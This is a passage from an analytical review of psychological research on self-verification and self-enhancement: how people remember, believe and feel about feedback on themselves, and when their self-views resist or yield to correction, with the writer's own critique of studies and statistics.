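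For the other student, participants did remember consistent feedback better. That seems to fit Swann's reply to Hastie and Kumar, although guessing could produce the same result. Let *m* be the share of choices a person really remembers, and *g* the chance that she guesses in line with her own opinion when she has forgotten. Her score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*g* on consistent feedback and *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*) on inconsistent feedback. If *m* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.7, she scores 82% and 58%, even though she remembers both kinds equally well. The option of saying "I don't remember" would have reduced guessing but probably did not eliminate it.

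The study also provides a mild test of mnemic neglect. The students tended to identify with characters they liked, so inconsistent feedback usually compared them with a character they liked less. They remembered this feedback about as well as the rest, perhaps because being compared with an unpopular character in a comedy isn't very threatening. The study may also be weak evidence about beliefs such as "I am worthless", because preferring one fictional office worker to another is not a firmly held self-view.

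The brain scans suggest that people's memory for feedback depends partly on what happens in the brain after they receive it. Brietzke and colleagues scanned the students while they rested for about eight minutes, and counted how often patterns of activity from the feedback session returned. They concentrated on the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in working out what other people are thinking. Students remembered inconsistent feedback about themselves best when the matching pattern returned a moderate number of times. The region's level of activity while they received the feedback did not predict their memory.

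The researchers speculate that students whose patterns returned very often were ruminating about why someone had misjudged them, but did not ask the students what they were thinking. Patterns associated with consistent feedback about the self returned as often as those associated with inconsistent feedback, so the scans do not show that the students dwelt more on being contradicted than on being confirmed.

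### Remembering feedback and accepting it

People can remember feedback without believing it. García‐Arch, Sabio‐Albert and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept*, studied how far people change their self-ratings after receiving feedback. In their first experiment they also asked participants to recall the feedback, but their conclusions rest on the self-ratings, so the paper is better evidence about belief than about memory.

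The participants, mostly Spanish undergraduates, recorded descriptions of their personalities. They believed three other people had listened and rated them, but a computer program had generated the ratings. They first said whether each adjective in a long list, such as "sociable", described them. They then rated themselves on a selection of these traits, saw the supposed ratings from others, and later rated themselves again.

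García-Arch and colleagues call feedback "congruent" if it pushes a self-rating further toward the person's original yes-or-no answer about a trait. If a woman says that she is not sociable and rates herself 30 out of 100, a rating of 20 from others is congruent and a rating of 40 is incongruent, although both are ten points from her own. In Swann's theory, both ratings would misjudge her, because neither matches how she sees herself.

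In the first experiment, participants accepted so many flattering descriptions of themselves that positive feedback usually matched their self-views and negative feedback usually didn't. The researchers therefore selected equal numbers of flattering and unflattering self-judgments from each participant for the next two experiments.

The third experiment is the most informative because it also kept congruent and incongruent ratings equally far from people's own. Its 45 participants moved their self-ratings about 6 points out of 100 towards positive congruent feedback and about 2.5 points towards negative congruent feedback. Positive incongruent feedback had no reliable effect, but participants moved about 4 points away from negative incongruent feedback. The general pattern remained the next day among the 40 who returned.

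People in this experiment therefore protected their self-views by giving less weight to feedback that opposed them, and could have done so without forgetting any of it. The woman who said she was unsociable would have ignored the rating of 40 and moved some way towards the rating of 20. Her answer to the yes-or-no question would stay the same, but her self-rating would become more extreme. García-Arch and colleagues describe this as a drive for stability, although "stability" describes the yes-or-no answer better than the self-rating.

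In a fourth experiment, 40 people rated a stranger instead of themselves. They were more willing to accept feedback that went against their first opinion than people had been when rating themselves, at least if the feedback was favourable. This suggests that people guard their views of themselves more closely than their views of others, and that a general bias towards confirming evidence isn't the whole explanation. However, the comparison is between separate groups in separate experiments, and people usually know far more about themselves than about a stranger they have heard speak for seven minutes.

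### How much weight the memory claim can bear

The best evidence that people selectively remember what confirms a negative self-view is still Study 3, an experiment from 1981. Story's experiment supports the same conclusion but is tiny. Brietzke and colleagues found no reliable difference, and the work on mnemic neglect mostly concerns feedback that is both threatening and disconfirming. It is reasonable to think that self-views influence memory in some circumstances, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that people with negative self-views steadily forget praise, or estimating how fast they would.

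As broader evidence for these biases, Swann cites several studies in which people overestimated how closely their friends' opinions of them matched their own. He suggests that selective attention, memory and interpretation may be responsible. But friends are often too polite to say what they think, so people could overestimate the match without ignoring or forgetting any feedback. Swann also points out that such biases would cause trouble if they were too strong. A man who couldn't see that his wife admired him would constantly misread her, and she might eventually give up on the relationship.

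Self-verification theory could still hold without this step. People who choose critical company hear less praise, and people who discount praise can remember it without changing their self-view. But the idea that memory itself makes a self-view progressively harder to correct would have to be dropped, since it requires a memory bias that persists over months or years. The experiments described here tested memory within a session or followed self-ratings for a day.

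The weakness of the human evidence also limits what we can conclude from it about agents. An agent's software may store only some records, or retrieve those that most resemble the agent's self-description, whether or not human memory works that way. Researchers can inspect those rules and check which records the agent receives, but they have to infer the rules of human memory from what people can recall and write down after an experiment.

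## Believing criticism and enjoying praise

A woman who thinks she is dislikable may remember a compliment and still decide that it is wrong, even if it cheers her up. In 1975 the psychologist J. S. Shrauger proposed that people usually believe feedback that fits their self-view, but that everyone feels better after praise. His evidence came from separate experiments, some on beliefs and others on feelings, so differences in procedure could have produced the contrast. In *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (1987), Swann, Griffin and colleagues measured both beliefs and feelings in the same people.

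### The speech experiment

Swann and his colleagues recruited psychology students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth on a scale of social self-esteem. Each participant read aloud from Desmond Morris's *The Naked Ape* in front of a one-way mirror. They believed that someone behind the mirror, who could not hear them, was forming an impression of them from their manner alone.

Five minutes later, the experimenter brought in a handwritten note the researchers had prepared in advance. One version described the speaker as socially self-confident and at ease with strangers, and the other as anxious and doubtful of their own social competence. Participants then rated the note's accuracy and the evaluator's competence, among other things, and completed a mood checklist. Accuracy scores could range from 5 to 45.

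| Average accuracy rating | Favourable note | Unfavourable note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive self-views | 32.45 | 10.50 | 21.95 |
| Negative self-views | 20.62 | 29.22 | −8.60 |

The last column gives *P*₊ and *P*₋, each group's preference for favourable feedback. Their average, 6.7 points, is the self-enhancement effect. Statisticians call this the *main effect* of favourability, the difference that praise makes when both groups count equally. The gap between *P*₊ and *P*₋, 30.6 points, is the self-verification effect, or the *interaction* between favourability and self-view, which is how much the effect of praise depends on what people already think of themselves.

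Both effects were statistically significant. *P*₋ was below zero, so people with negative self-views found criticism more accurate than praise. They also thought the critic was a better judge of people.

Swann and colleagues calculated that the interaction accounted for 88% of the systematic variation in accuracy ratings, while favourability accounted for only 5%. The 5% is so low partly because the four groups differed in size, from 18 people to 32. If each group counts equally, the averages in the table give shares of about 81% and 15%, so self-verification still explains most of the variation, but by a smaller margin.

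The "negative" group had only slightly negative views of themselves. They averaged 46 on a scale from 16 to 80, just below its midpoint of 48, while the positive group averaged 70. The unfavourable note may therefore have matched the negative group's self-views less closely than the favourable note matched the positive group's, which could explain some of the apparent self-enhancement.

Some participants may also have accepted the criticism because it was true. Two observers watched the speeches and rated people with negative self-views as less sociable and less self-confident than the others. Being certain of one's self-view should strengthen self-verification, but it made no difference to any of the reactions.

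### Feeling worse while agreeing

People felt better after praise than after criticism, whatever their view of themselves. On a mood scale from 0 to 89, where higher is better, those with positive self-views averaged 67 after praise and 55 after criticism, and those with negative self-views averaged 60 and 52. The difference between praise and criticism was somewhat smaller in the second group, but not significantly so. People with negative self-views believed the criticism but still felt worse after it, which is the "crossfire" in the paper's title.

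The effect on mood was also short-lived. Half the participants answered the mood questions first, and their moods after praise and criticism differed by about 15 points. Among those who rated the note's accuracy first, the gap was 5 points. The order did not affect the accuracy ratings. The feeling may have faded in the few minutes that had passed, or thinking about accuracy may have dampened it. Either way, a compliment could briefly please someone without changing her opinion of herself.

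Swann and his colleagues attributed the two reactions to separate mental systems, a fast emotional one and a slower analytical one. They later used much the same idea to explain why people in a hurry chose the admirer.

### The pattern across studies

Kwang and Swann tested Shrauger's proposal against the wider literature. They converted each study's results into two correlations, one for each motive, then averaged each correlation across studies, giving larger studies more weight.

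| Type of response | Studies | Participants | Self-verification | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about feedback (cognitive) | 38 | 3,974 | .30 | .18 |
| Feelings (affective) | 25 | 4,112 | .13 | .29 |
| Seeking feedback | 19 | 1,624 | .25 | .22 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | 862 | .19 | .05 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | 1,529 | .08 | .31 |

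The first two rows match Shrauger's proposal. The third leaves out a difference between people's choices and their stated preferences. Self-verification was stronger when people had to choose which feedback to see (.32 against .18), but self-enhancement was stronger when they rated how much they would like to see each kind (.41 against .27).

The self-verification figures measure the difference between people with positive and negative self-views, so there can be an effect even if both groups prefer praise. In the speech experiment, for example, people with positive self-views liked the admirer 5.9 points more than the critic, and the smaller preference of 2.9 points among people with negative self-views counts as self-verification.

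Kwang and Swann defend this definition by arguing that the theory is about how well feedback matches a self-view. Someone who thinks she is slightly awkward, for example, may find mild praise more accurate than harsh criticism. Their argument is reasonable, but under this definition the .30 for beliefs does not show that people with negative self-views generally believe criticism more than praise.

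There is also a problem with how Kwang and Swann tested which motive was stronger. Their test divides the average difference between the two effects, *M*, by its standard error:

*t* = *M* / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *s* is how much the difference varies from study to study, and *n* is the number of independent observations. Values of *t* beyond about 2 usually count as significant. For feedback seeking, *M* is .028 and *s* is .25, and Kwang and Swann report a *t* of about 4.5 in favour of self-verification. That is the result if *n* is 1,624, the number of participants. But *s* describes variation between studies, so *n* should be the number of studies, which is 19. That makes *t* about 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference.

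The same correction reduces *t* for feelings from 39 to about 3, so the lead for self-enhancement there remains significant. For beliefs, the result depends on which studies are included. Kwang and Swann's test appears to cover all 45 studies they found, including seven they excluded from the final averages, and with *n* = 45 its *t* falls from 17 to about 1.7. The gap is wider in the 38 studies they kept, and would probably be significant. These rough calculations treat large and small studies alike.

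The exclusions matter most for ratings of accuracy. Self-enhancement was stronger across all 19 studies (.27 against .20), but self-verification was slightly stronger in the 15 left after the exclusions (.33 against .31). In one of the excluded studies, by Moreland and Sweeney (1984), students with low self-esteem generally thought that good results on a midterm exam described them better than bad ones.

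Swann and his colleagues had objected that Moreland and Sweeney simply divided the class in half, so many of the students they labelled "low" probably had fairly high self-esteem. Kwang and Swann excluded the study because it controlled for the students' expectations, and self-views presumably work through expectations. Both objections are plausible, though they come from researchers whose theory the study contradicts.

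At least one of the questionable figures seems to understate self-verification. Kwang and Swann list the speech experiment's effects on accuracy as .28 for self-verification and .30 for self-enhancement, but the test statistics in the original article imply about .67 and .41. Because the experiment had only 98 participants, correcting the entry would raise the average for self-verification by about .01.

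### The case for self-enhancement

Constantine Sedikides has argued for many years that self-enhancement is the stronger motive. In *Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process* (1993), he had people choose questions to ask themselves to find out whether they had a certain trait. They chose more revealing questions about important good traits, such as trustworthiness, than about important bad ones, such as unkindness. When they answered, they tended to confirm the good traits and deny the bad ones.

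A later experiment by Sedikides and Green avoids Kwang and Swann's objection that most of the 1993 experiments did not measure lasting self-views. *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection Motivation* (Sedikides, Skowronski and Gaertner, 2004) reports that the experiment included people who had described themselves as untrustworthy or unkind. They recalled more of the good behaviours in their feedback than the bad, as did people who had described themselves favourably. Swann and Read found the opposite in 1981, and the later result further weakens the claim that people with negative self-views selectively remember criticism.

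*Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides and Gregg, 2008) draws on a much wider range of evidence. Drivers in hospital after causing an accident still considered themselves no worse than other drivers. People scrutinise an unwelcome medical result more closely than a welcome one, but only when the result is their own. Many of these biases shrink when people first write about a value that matters to them. Students who had done so, for example, exaggerated their grades less. This is what one would expect if exaggerating protected their self-regard, since the writing had just bolstered it.

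Swann replies that most people have positive self-views, so someone who rejects bad news about himself may be defending what he already believes. But this doesn't explain why so many people's self-views are too flattering to begin with. Self-verification could explain why the drivers disregarded recent evidence that they drove badly, but something else must have made them think so well of their driving in the first place. Self-enhancement may inflate self-views as they form, and self-verification may then keep them in place.

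Defenders of self-enhancement could also argue that feelings are the best guide to what people really want, but Kwang and Swann see no reason to trust feelings over choices or beliefs. They add that people may enjoy praise because it usually comes before something else they want, such as a job or a friend. They conclude that neither self-enhancement nor self-verification dominates the other.

The two sides are closer than they sometimes appear. Kwang and Swann cite Sedikides and Gregg's 2008 article for the claim that self-enhancement overrides other motives, but Sedikides and Gregg decline to say in that article which motive comes first. They made a stronger claim in their 2003 chapter, *Portraits of the Self*, where they called self-enhancement "arguably the pre-eminent one".

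### Belief without a motive

People with negative self-views may not want to confirm them. Gregg (2009), in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, accepts that they seek out criticism and that researchers have reliably replicated this behaviour, but he disputes the reason. In his view, they find criticism believable but not desirable, and they are too rational to seek out praise they think is false.

Gregg imagines a duckling who is sure he is ugly and longs to be a swan. One neighbour thinks he is beautiful and another thinks he is ugly. If the duckling wants to learn about himself, he has no reason to consult the first, because he thinks that neighbour is wrong. He goes to the second, though he would love the first to be right. Gregg calls this *raison oblige* theory, because reason obliges people to believe some things they would rather not.

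The speech experiment fits Gregg's account well. Participants with negative self-views thought the criticism was accurate and were unhappy about it, as we would expect if they had heard an unwelcome truth. The account explains the marriage findings less well. Married people with negative self-views felt closest to spouses who also saw them negatively, and it is hard to see why an unwelcome truth would make anyone feel close. Gregg partly sets such cases aside by directing his argument at the wish for a coherent self and treating the wish for smooth relationships as part of a general need to belong.

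The dispute matters for therapy. If people with depression want to confirm that they are worthless, a therapist should expect them to resist encouragement, but better evidence might be enough to change their minds if they only believe it. Gregg worries that self-verification theory makes therapists and patients needlessly pessimistic.

### Blood pressure and facial expressions

People may say that praise made them feel better because they think it should have, or because they can't tell exactly what they feel. Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues therefore looked at reactions that are harder to control in *Consistency over flattery* (2013). Students at Berkeley and Harvard gave a speech in a mock job interview and then answered questions. Two interviewers trained by the researchers either smiled and praised them or frowned and criticised them.

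Participants reported feeling worse after criticism whatever their self-esteem. But among those who had received criticism, blood pressure during the questions rose more in people with higher self-esteem. People with low self-esteem had slightly higher blood pressure after praise than after criticism, though this difference was not quite significant.

At Berkeley, coders who watched the speeches without sound judged that people with high self-esteem looked unhappier after criticism than after praise. The feedback made no reliable difference to how people with low self-esteem looked. The Harvard students then made collages, which professional artists rated for creativity. Those with low self-esteem made more creative collages after criticism than after praise. Ayduk and colleagues suggest that feedback which contradicts a self-view uses up effort that people could put into the next task.

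The evidence for the effect on blood pressure is fairly weak. The interaction was significant when the researchers combined the data from the two universities (*p* = .017), but not at Berkeley (*p* = .11) or Harvard (*p* = .08) alone. "Low" self-esteem was also low only relative to the other participants. It meant one standard deviation below average, which was about 4.3 at Berkeley and 3.9 at Harvard on a scale from 1 to 6.

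Blood pressure is also an ambiguous measure, because it reflects how people appraise a situation as well as how they feel about it. Someone who expected criticism may be less shocked by it, and therefore calmer, without having wanted to hear it. The results give us reason to doubt that feelings depend only on how favourable feedback is, but they don't refute Gregg.

### Evidence from other cultures

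Some psychologists argue that self-enhancement is largely a Western habit, because people in East Asia tend to describe themselves more modestly. Sedikides and colleagues reply that people everywhere self-enhance on whatever their culture values. In one of their studies, Americans rated themselves above average on traits such as self-reliance, and Japanese participants on traits such as loyalty and cooperativeness.

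Sedikides and Gregg go further and suggest that a person who never appears to self-enhance may still be self-enhancing tactically, by accepting criticism now to have more to be proud of later. This could be true of some people, but it makes the claim that self-enhancement is universal very hard to test. Kwang and Swann's objection applies here too, since a Japanese participant who says she is loyal may just be reporting a settled view of herself.

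Seih, Buhrmester and colleagues addressed self-verification directly in a 2013 article, which Swann Lab's *Publications* (2016) lists with the subtitle "The Cross-Cultural Universality of Self-Verification". Universality would be hard for one article to establish. Kwang and Swann's averages can't settle the matter either, because they include only the American participants from a study that compared cultures.

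### Replication

Most experiments on self-verification date from before psychology's replication crisis, in which researchers repeated many well-known experiments and failed to get the same results. Small samples were common then, and journals tended to publish positive findings. Kwang and Swann asked other researchers for studies they might have missed, but they report no statistical check for unpublished results.

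In *Social Psychology's Empty-Self Metaphor and the Replication Crisis*, Klein and Swann (2026) criticise their field for treating the self as an empty vessel that situations fill. They link this assumption to research on social priming, in which subtle cues supposedly change how people behave. If they are right, effects that depend on people's lasting self-views might replicate more reliably, but researchers would have to repeat the experiments to find out.

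A recent German experiment comes close to doing so for beliefs about feedback. In *The Ego's Bodyguard*, Heine, Schmukle and Dufner (2025) fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data from 1,744 adults. Participants took a test of "social sensitivity" in which they judged people's emotions from photographs of their eyes. The researchers told a random half that they had done better than 80% of people, and the rest that they had done better than only 20%. Everyone then rated how valid the test was.

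Those who received the bad result thought the test was less valid, by about 0.84 standard deviations. This is the main effect self-enhancement theory predicts. The difference was larger among people with high self-esteem, and especially among those who had rated their own social sensitivity highly. That is the interaction Swann and his colleagues found in 1987, in a sample almost eighteen times as large.

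Heine and colleagues interpret the interaction differently. They argue that people with high self-esteem have more to protect, so bad news threatens them more. If so, self-enhancement produces the interaction, and Kwang and Swann's statistical test would wrongly count it as evidence for self-verification. The two explanations are hardest to separate when, as here, the main finding is that confident people reject criticism. They can be distinguished if people with negative self-views find criticism more credible than praise, as they did in the speech experiment, because someone protecting her self-regard would have no reason to trust the critic more.

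## How people resist correction and when their self-views change

A woman who thinks she is dislikable can disbelieve a compliment. She can also argue with the man who complimented her, or treat him so coldly that he changes his mind. Swann calls this crisis self-verification. In routine self-verification, people stay among those who already see them as they see themselves, and most rarely need to do more.

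### Answering back

Swann and Craig Hill studied such a crisis in 1982, with people who saw themselves as either dominant or submissive. Each participant played a game with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers, and the two took turns as leader and assistant. During a break, the experimenter asked them to decide who would lead the next round. The partner then remarked that the participant seemed either dominant or submissive.

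When the partner called participants dominant or submissive, those who already saw themselves that way let the remark pass. The others objected. Those who saw themselves as dominant then acted especially dominant, and those who saw themselves as submissive acted especially submissive.

After a remark contradicted their view of their own dominance, participants who had no chance to respond before rating themselves again changed their self-ratings, while those who could respond changed theirs very little.

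The participants may have been protecting a practical interest rather than a self-view. Someone who dislikes being in charge might act submissively when a partner calls her dominant, to avoid having to lead the next round. Kaufman (1989), in *Toward a Resolution of Self-Enhancement and Self-Consistency Processes*, raised this objection and repeated part of the experiment without asking anyone to choose a leader. Her 80 participants were women who had scored in the top or bottom third on a scale of dominance.

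Kaufman also gave each woman a letter, supposedly from Princeton researchers, claiming that one of the two traits was more desirable and led to greater success. The women's original self-views made no difference to how strongly they resisted the partner's remark. They tended to resist when the partner said they had the less desirable trait, and their self-ratings tended to move towards the more desirable one, but neither tendency quite reached statistical significance. Their self-ratings also shifted towards the trait the partner said they had, even though every woman had a minute to reply.

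Kaufman concluded that people prefer self-enhancement when they have the opportunity. But she had left out the leadership decision and added a letter, and no group played the game without reading one, so either change could explain why she didn't find the original effect. Her thesis is a reason to be cautious about Swann and Hill's result, particularly about why their participants resisted, but it does not overturn it.

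### Certainty on both sides

Some of Swann and Hill's participants resisted more than others, and Swann suspected that those who resisted more were surer of their self-views. Swann and Ely tested this in 1984 by giving interviewers false expectations about the people they would meet. An interviewer might be told, for example, that an extravert was an introvert. The interviewers then asked questions that invited answers matching what they expected. Someone expecting an introvert might ask what the other person disliked about parties.

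People who were certain of their self-view resisted these questions, and the interviewers eventually changed their minds. People who were unsure tended to give the answers the interviewer expected, but only if the interviewer was very confident. Kaufman notes that the false expectation prevailed only in this combination.

The researchers controlled what the interviewers believed, but they could only measure how certain the other participants were. People who are certain that they are extraverts may also be more extraverted, and so harder to lead into talking like introverts. Certainty also made no difference in the speech experiment, where participants had nobody to argue with. Certainty may matter more for how people behave when challenged than for whether they privately believe the challenge.

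People may even resist correction by undermining their own performance. In 1972, Marecek and Mettee told people with low self-esteem that they had succeeded at a task, then watched how they performed afterwards. Those who were certain of their low opinion of themselves did poorly, while those who were unsure of it tried to do well. Swann believes the first group did poorly on purpose, to protect their belief that they were incompetent.

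Anxiety is another possible explanation. Ashokkumar and Swann cite a 2005 study by Wood and colleagues in which success made people with low self-esteem anxious, and anxious people may perform worse without meaning to. Either way, performing poorly would give them more evidence for their old self-view.

The importance of a self-view can matter as well as its certainty. A man may be quite sure he can't sing but not care if someone disagrees. Hazel Markus's 1977 research suggests that people more readily dismiss threats to self-views they consider important. Swann also thought that an extremely certain person might not bother to argue, though by 1987 he had not yet met such a participant.

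### Partners who restore the old self-view

Even if someone accepts a correction, the people she lives with may talk her out of it. Swann and Predmore tested this in 1985 with couples who had been together for an average of 18 months. They separated the partners and asked one to describe the other. The descriptions correlated at .41 with the described partners' self-views, matching closely in some couples and less closely in others.

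The person who had been described then took a fake version of a test in which people tell stories about pictures. Afterwards they joined either their partner or a stranger in another room, where the experimenter gave them made-up results that contradicted their self-view. The two had five minutes together before the experimenter measured the person's self-view again.

People who spent the five minutes with a partner who saw them as they saw themselves were largely unaffected by the results. Partners whose views matched less closely gave some protection, and strangers gave none. The protection was just as strong for people with low self-esteem who had received good results. Their partners helped them keep a poor opinion of themselves, probably without meaning any harm.

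The researchers didn't decide which couples would agree, so the couples who did may have differed in other ways, such as talking more openly or trusting each other more. The comparison with strangers is less open to this problem, but it doesn't show whether a partner protects a self-view by agreeing with it or just by being familiar and comforting. Five minutes in a laboratory is also a short test of what Swann fears will happen in therapy, where a patient learns to take pride in her strengths and then goes home each week to a contemptuous husband. Swann adds that if she improves, her husband may press her to stop treatment.

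### How malleable are self-views?

Kenneth Gergen and other psychologists argued in the 1970s that people's views of themselves change quickly with their social surroundings. They could point to many experiments in which people changed their self-ratings after hearing what someone thought of them. In a 1989 study by Kunda and Sanitioso, people who merely read that extraversion, or introversion, led to success then saw themselves as having more of that trait.

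Swann objects that self-views are much harder to change outside the laboratory. Therapists often fail to change them after months of work, and studies that followed people for up to 35 years found that self-views and related traits stayed stable. He thinks this is because experimenters usually contradict people and then put them in "interpersonal straitjackets", with no way to respond. In ordinary life, people can argue and then go home to others who agree with them.

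He also distinguishes a lasting self-conception from a passing self-image, comparing them to a whole film and a single frame. An experiment might change how capable a woman feels that afternoon without changing her general view of her abilities. The distinction is plausible, but psychologists could use it to explain away results that contradict the theory, by deciding afterward that any change that faded was only to the self-image and any that lasted was to the self-conception. To prevent this, they would need to tell the two apart before seeing how long the change lasted.

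The long-term studies are also limited, because we can't tell from them how often anyone challenged those self-views. People may also keep a self-view because it is accurate. A man who is still shy at sixty can go on believing he is shy without resisting any correction.

A study of real relationships supports a more moderate view than either side's evidence does. In *Identity Negotiation in Roommate Relationships*, McNulty and Swann (1994) followed 69 pairs of new college roommates, then another 95 pairs the next year. The students rated themselves and each other in the second and twelfth weeks of term.

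In the first group, roommates' early opinions predicted changes in self-ratings on five of ten qualities. On those five, a student whose roommate rated her one standard deviation higher later rated herself 0.14 to 0.23 standard deviations higher than a student with the same initial self-rating. Unfavourable opinions had as much influence as favourable ones. In the second group the effect appeared only for academic ability, which had not shown it in the first, so it is hard to say which self-views a roommate can change.

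Self-views influenced roommates' opinions more consistently, with effects for academic and athletic ability in both groups. Students' self-ratings were also fairly stable. In the second group, early self-ratings predicted later ones with coefficients from .59 to .83. But McNulty and Swann point out that a roommate is only one of many people in a student's life, and that people rarely say outright what they think of each other. The small effect of one roommate could become large if everyone the student knew held the same opinion.

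Students' views of their own athletic ability and looks moved towards their roommate's opinion if they considered the roommate knowledgeable, and away from it if they did not. Praise from someone who seems uninformed could therefore do harm.

Recent experiments suggest that self-views can change more than Swann's account might lead us to expect. *Exploring Asymmetries in Self-Concept Change After Discrepant Feedback* (Brotzeller and Gollwitzer, 2024) reports four studies with 1,438 people. Their self-views changed more when feedback was further from what they already believed about themselves, and more after negative feedback than after positive. This is hard to reconcile with García-Arch and colleagues' finding that people shifted their self-view away from criticism that contradicted it.

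Participants in such experiments might only be telling the researchers what they seem to want to hear. Brotzeller (2025) tested this possibility in a dissertation covering nine studies and found that it explained some of the change under particular conditions, but not all of it. This finding weakens a traditional objection to the laboratory evidence, but it doesn't show whether the changes would last through a week at home.

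### Change that people do not notice

People can only argue with a correction if they notice it. McNulty and Swann examined an older theory that people change their self-views because they realise what others think of them. They could test it only for academic ability, and the data didn't support it. Students' views of their own ability had moved towards their roommates' opinions, but the students' beliefs about those opinions did not explain the change.

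A roommate's opinion may first affect how a student behaves. If her roommate keeps asking her for help with assignments, she may study more, notice that she is studying more, and conclude that she is good at it, without anyone making a claim about her that she could dispute. Psychologists call it *self-perception* when people infer what they are like from watching what they do.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) gave people false beliefs about political opinions they had expressed earlier. They used choice blindness, a technique in which researchers secretly alter a person's answer and see whether the person notices. People who accept the altered answer often go on to give reasons for it. Strandberg and colleagues found that the false beliefs and the invented reasons could lead to lasting changes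 in attitude.

A view on taxation is probably easier to change than a belief that one is worthless, so the result may not apply to self-views. It does show that wanting to stay consistent can lead people away from their original opinion if they are mistaken about what it was.

*I Think, Therefore I Change* (2025) presents evidence that people change their self-views after contradictory feedback because they consciously reflect on it. In the experiments on hurried choices, however, people needed time to think before they would choose a critic who agreed with them. Thinking about a compliment could lead someone to accept it or to find reasons to reject it, perhaps depending partly on how certain she is of her self-view. There may be more than one route to change, and only some may require much thought.

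### Questions that overstate a person's view

Swann, Pelham and Chidester (1988) tried to change people's minds by using their resistance. Their questions about the roles of men and women assumed a view slightly more extreme than each person's own. Conservative participants, for example, heard questions such as "Why do you think men always make better bosses than women?"

Suppose a man places himself at 7 on a scale where 10 is the most conservative, and he is asked why men make better bosses than women, a question that assumes he is a 9. If he is sure of his position, he will want to correct the mistake, perhaps by describing a woman he enjoyed working for. After hearing himself defend female bosses, he may decide that he is more of a 6. If he is unsure, he may go along with the question, think of some reasons, and end up at 8.

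The researchers found that confident people resisted the questions and moved in the opposite direction, while people who were unsure moved the way the questions led. In a second experiment, they got the same result and checked whether beliefs had really changed, since a man who heard such an extreme question might call himself a 6 just because his idea of a 10 had shifted. People's positions had changed, not just their understanding of the scale.

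Swann compares this to a technique in which a therapist exaggerates a patient's low opinion of herself, for example by describing an unassertive woman as a complete doormat. The therapist hopes she will object and become more assertive by doing so. But the experiments concerned beliefs about men and women, not self-views, and their results also imply that a patient who was less certain of her low opinion than the therapist supposed might agree that she was a doormat.

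The confident participants may also have resisted because they disliked being pushed. Research on *reactance*, people's tendency to reassert their freedom when they feel pressured, has found that they will back away from their own opinion if someone urges it too forcefully. Swann treats reactance as a special case of self-verification in which people defend their view of themselves as independent. He may be right, but a simple dislike of pressure would produce the same behaviour. He accepts that, whatever the explanation, these strategies were designed to produce short-term change.

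### Making praise easier to accept

Several researchers have tried to make praise less threatening instead of provoking an argument. In a 2007 study by Marigold, Holmes and Ross, people recalled a compliment from their romantic partner and wrote about why the partner admired them. The exercise made people with low self-esteem happier, raised their self-esteem at that moment and made them more satisfied with the relationship. These benefits lasted at least two weeks. In a 2010 follow-up, people with low self-esteem who did the exercise also behaved less negatively when something threatened the relationship.

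Zunick, Fazio and Vasey (2015) used a similar exercise for achievements. People thought of a past success, such as a speech that had gone well, and wrote about why they had succeeded. Those with negative self-views then rated their ability more highly and kept trying after a later failure. In both exercises, people only have to explain the good news, which is assumed to be true. Someone explaining why her speech went well has already partly accepted that she can speak in public.

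A small change in wording can make such an exercise backfire. According to Ashokkumar and Swann, asking people with low self-esteem to consider what a compliment means in general can remind them that it conflicts with their self-view. In a 2017 study by Kille and colleagues, people with low self-esteem enjoyed a compliment as much as anyone else if they thought about it in concrete terms. A woman might accept that she was thoughtful on Tuesday, when she brought her husband lunch, without deciding whether she is a thoughtful person. But if she treats the compliment as being about Tuesday, it may do little to change her self-view.

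The longest benefit Ashokkumar and Swann report for any of these exercises lasted two weeks. They conclude that psychologists still know "precious little" about how to raise self-esteem permanently, almost forty years after Swann first set out self-verification theory.

People may also become more open to correction if they feel secure about something else. Cohen, Aronson and Steele, in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, found that evidence against people's views persuaded them more after they had affirmed another source of self-worth. This finding again concerns beliefs in general. If it also holds for self-views, affirmation would presumably help most with criticism, because a person who rejects praise that seems false has less need of reassurance.

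Therapists can offer security by agreeing with some of a patient's self-criticism. Finn and Tonsager (1992) built warm relationships with people awaiting therapy and then gave them accurate feedback from a personality test, some of it very unflattering. Two weeks later, these people had higher self-esteem and fewer psychological problems than a comparison group that had received no feedback. Swann suggests that they felt understood and were relieved that someone could know their faults and still like them. Because the comparison group received no feedback, the study doesn't show whether a warm conversation and some undeserved praise would have helped as much.

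### New roles and different treatment

Swann argues that a change lasts only if people reorganise how they see themselves and those around them begin to support the new self-view. He thinks the change most often starts with the community. When a graduate student joins the faculty, for instance, students and colleagues suddenly treat her as an authority, and she gradually comes to see herself as one. The new role changes many of her relationships at once, so fewer people are left to confirm her old self-view.

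This is a sensible account of how adults change, but Swann supports it with familiar examples rather than measurements. The best evidence he and McNulty cite comes from children. Felson found in 1989 that parents' opinions predicted later changes in how their children saw themselves, and Cole found the same for teachers and classmates in 1991. The adults in these studies may have noticed a child's real abilities before the child did. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because McNulty and Swann still found that roommates had an influence after controlling for students' measured abilities.

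Ashokkumar and Swann suggest that a new relationship could offer a similar chance to change a negative self-view. People with negative self-views welcome admiration while they are dating. If they kept accepting it long enough, they might come to believe it before they began to want a partner who agreed with their old self-view, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

### When correction fails and when it succeeds

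Correction is more likely to fail when:

- the person is certain of the self-view, especially if someone challenges it face to face;
- she can answer back at once, although Kaufman's participants changed their self-ratings even when they could;
- she returns to a partner who shares her old self-view, an effect that Swann and Predmore observed over five minutes.

It is more likely to succeed when:

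- she is unsure of herself and the other person is confident, which can also lead her to accept something false;
- she thinks the other person is a good judge of the quality in question;
- the correction asks her to explain a success or a compliment instead of debating whether she deserved it, with benefits known to last two weeks;
- someone overstates her own view and she is confident enough to object, though the experiments tested social attitudes and not self-views;
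- the people around her treat her differently and continue to do so, which is the most plausible route to lasting change but has little direct evidence in adults.

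## Models of selective memory: lock-in, path dependence and drift

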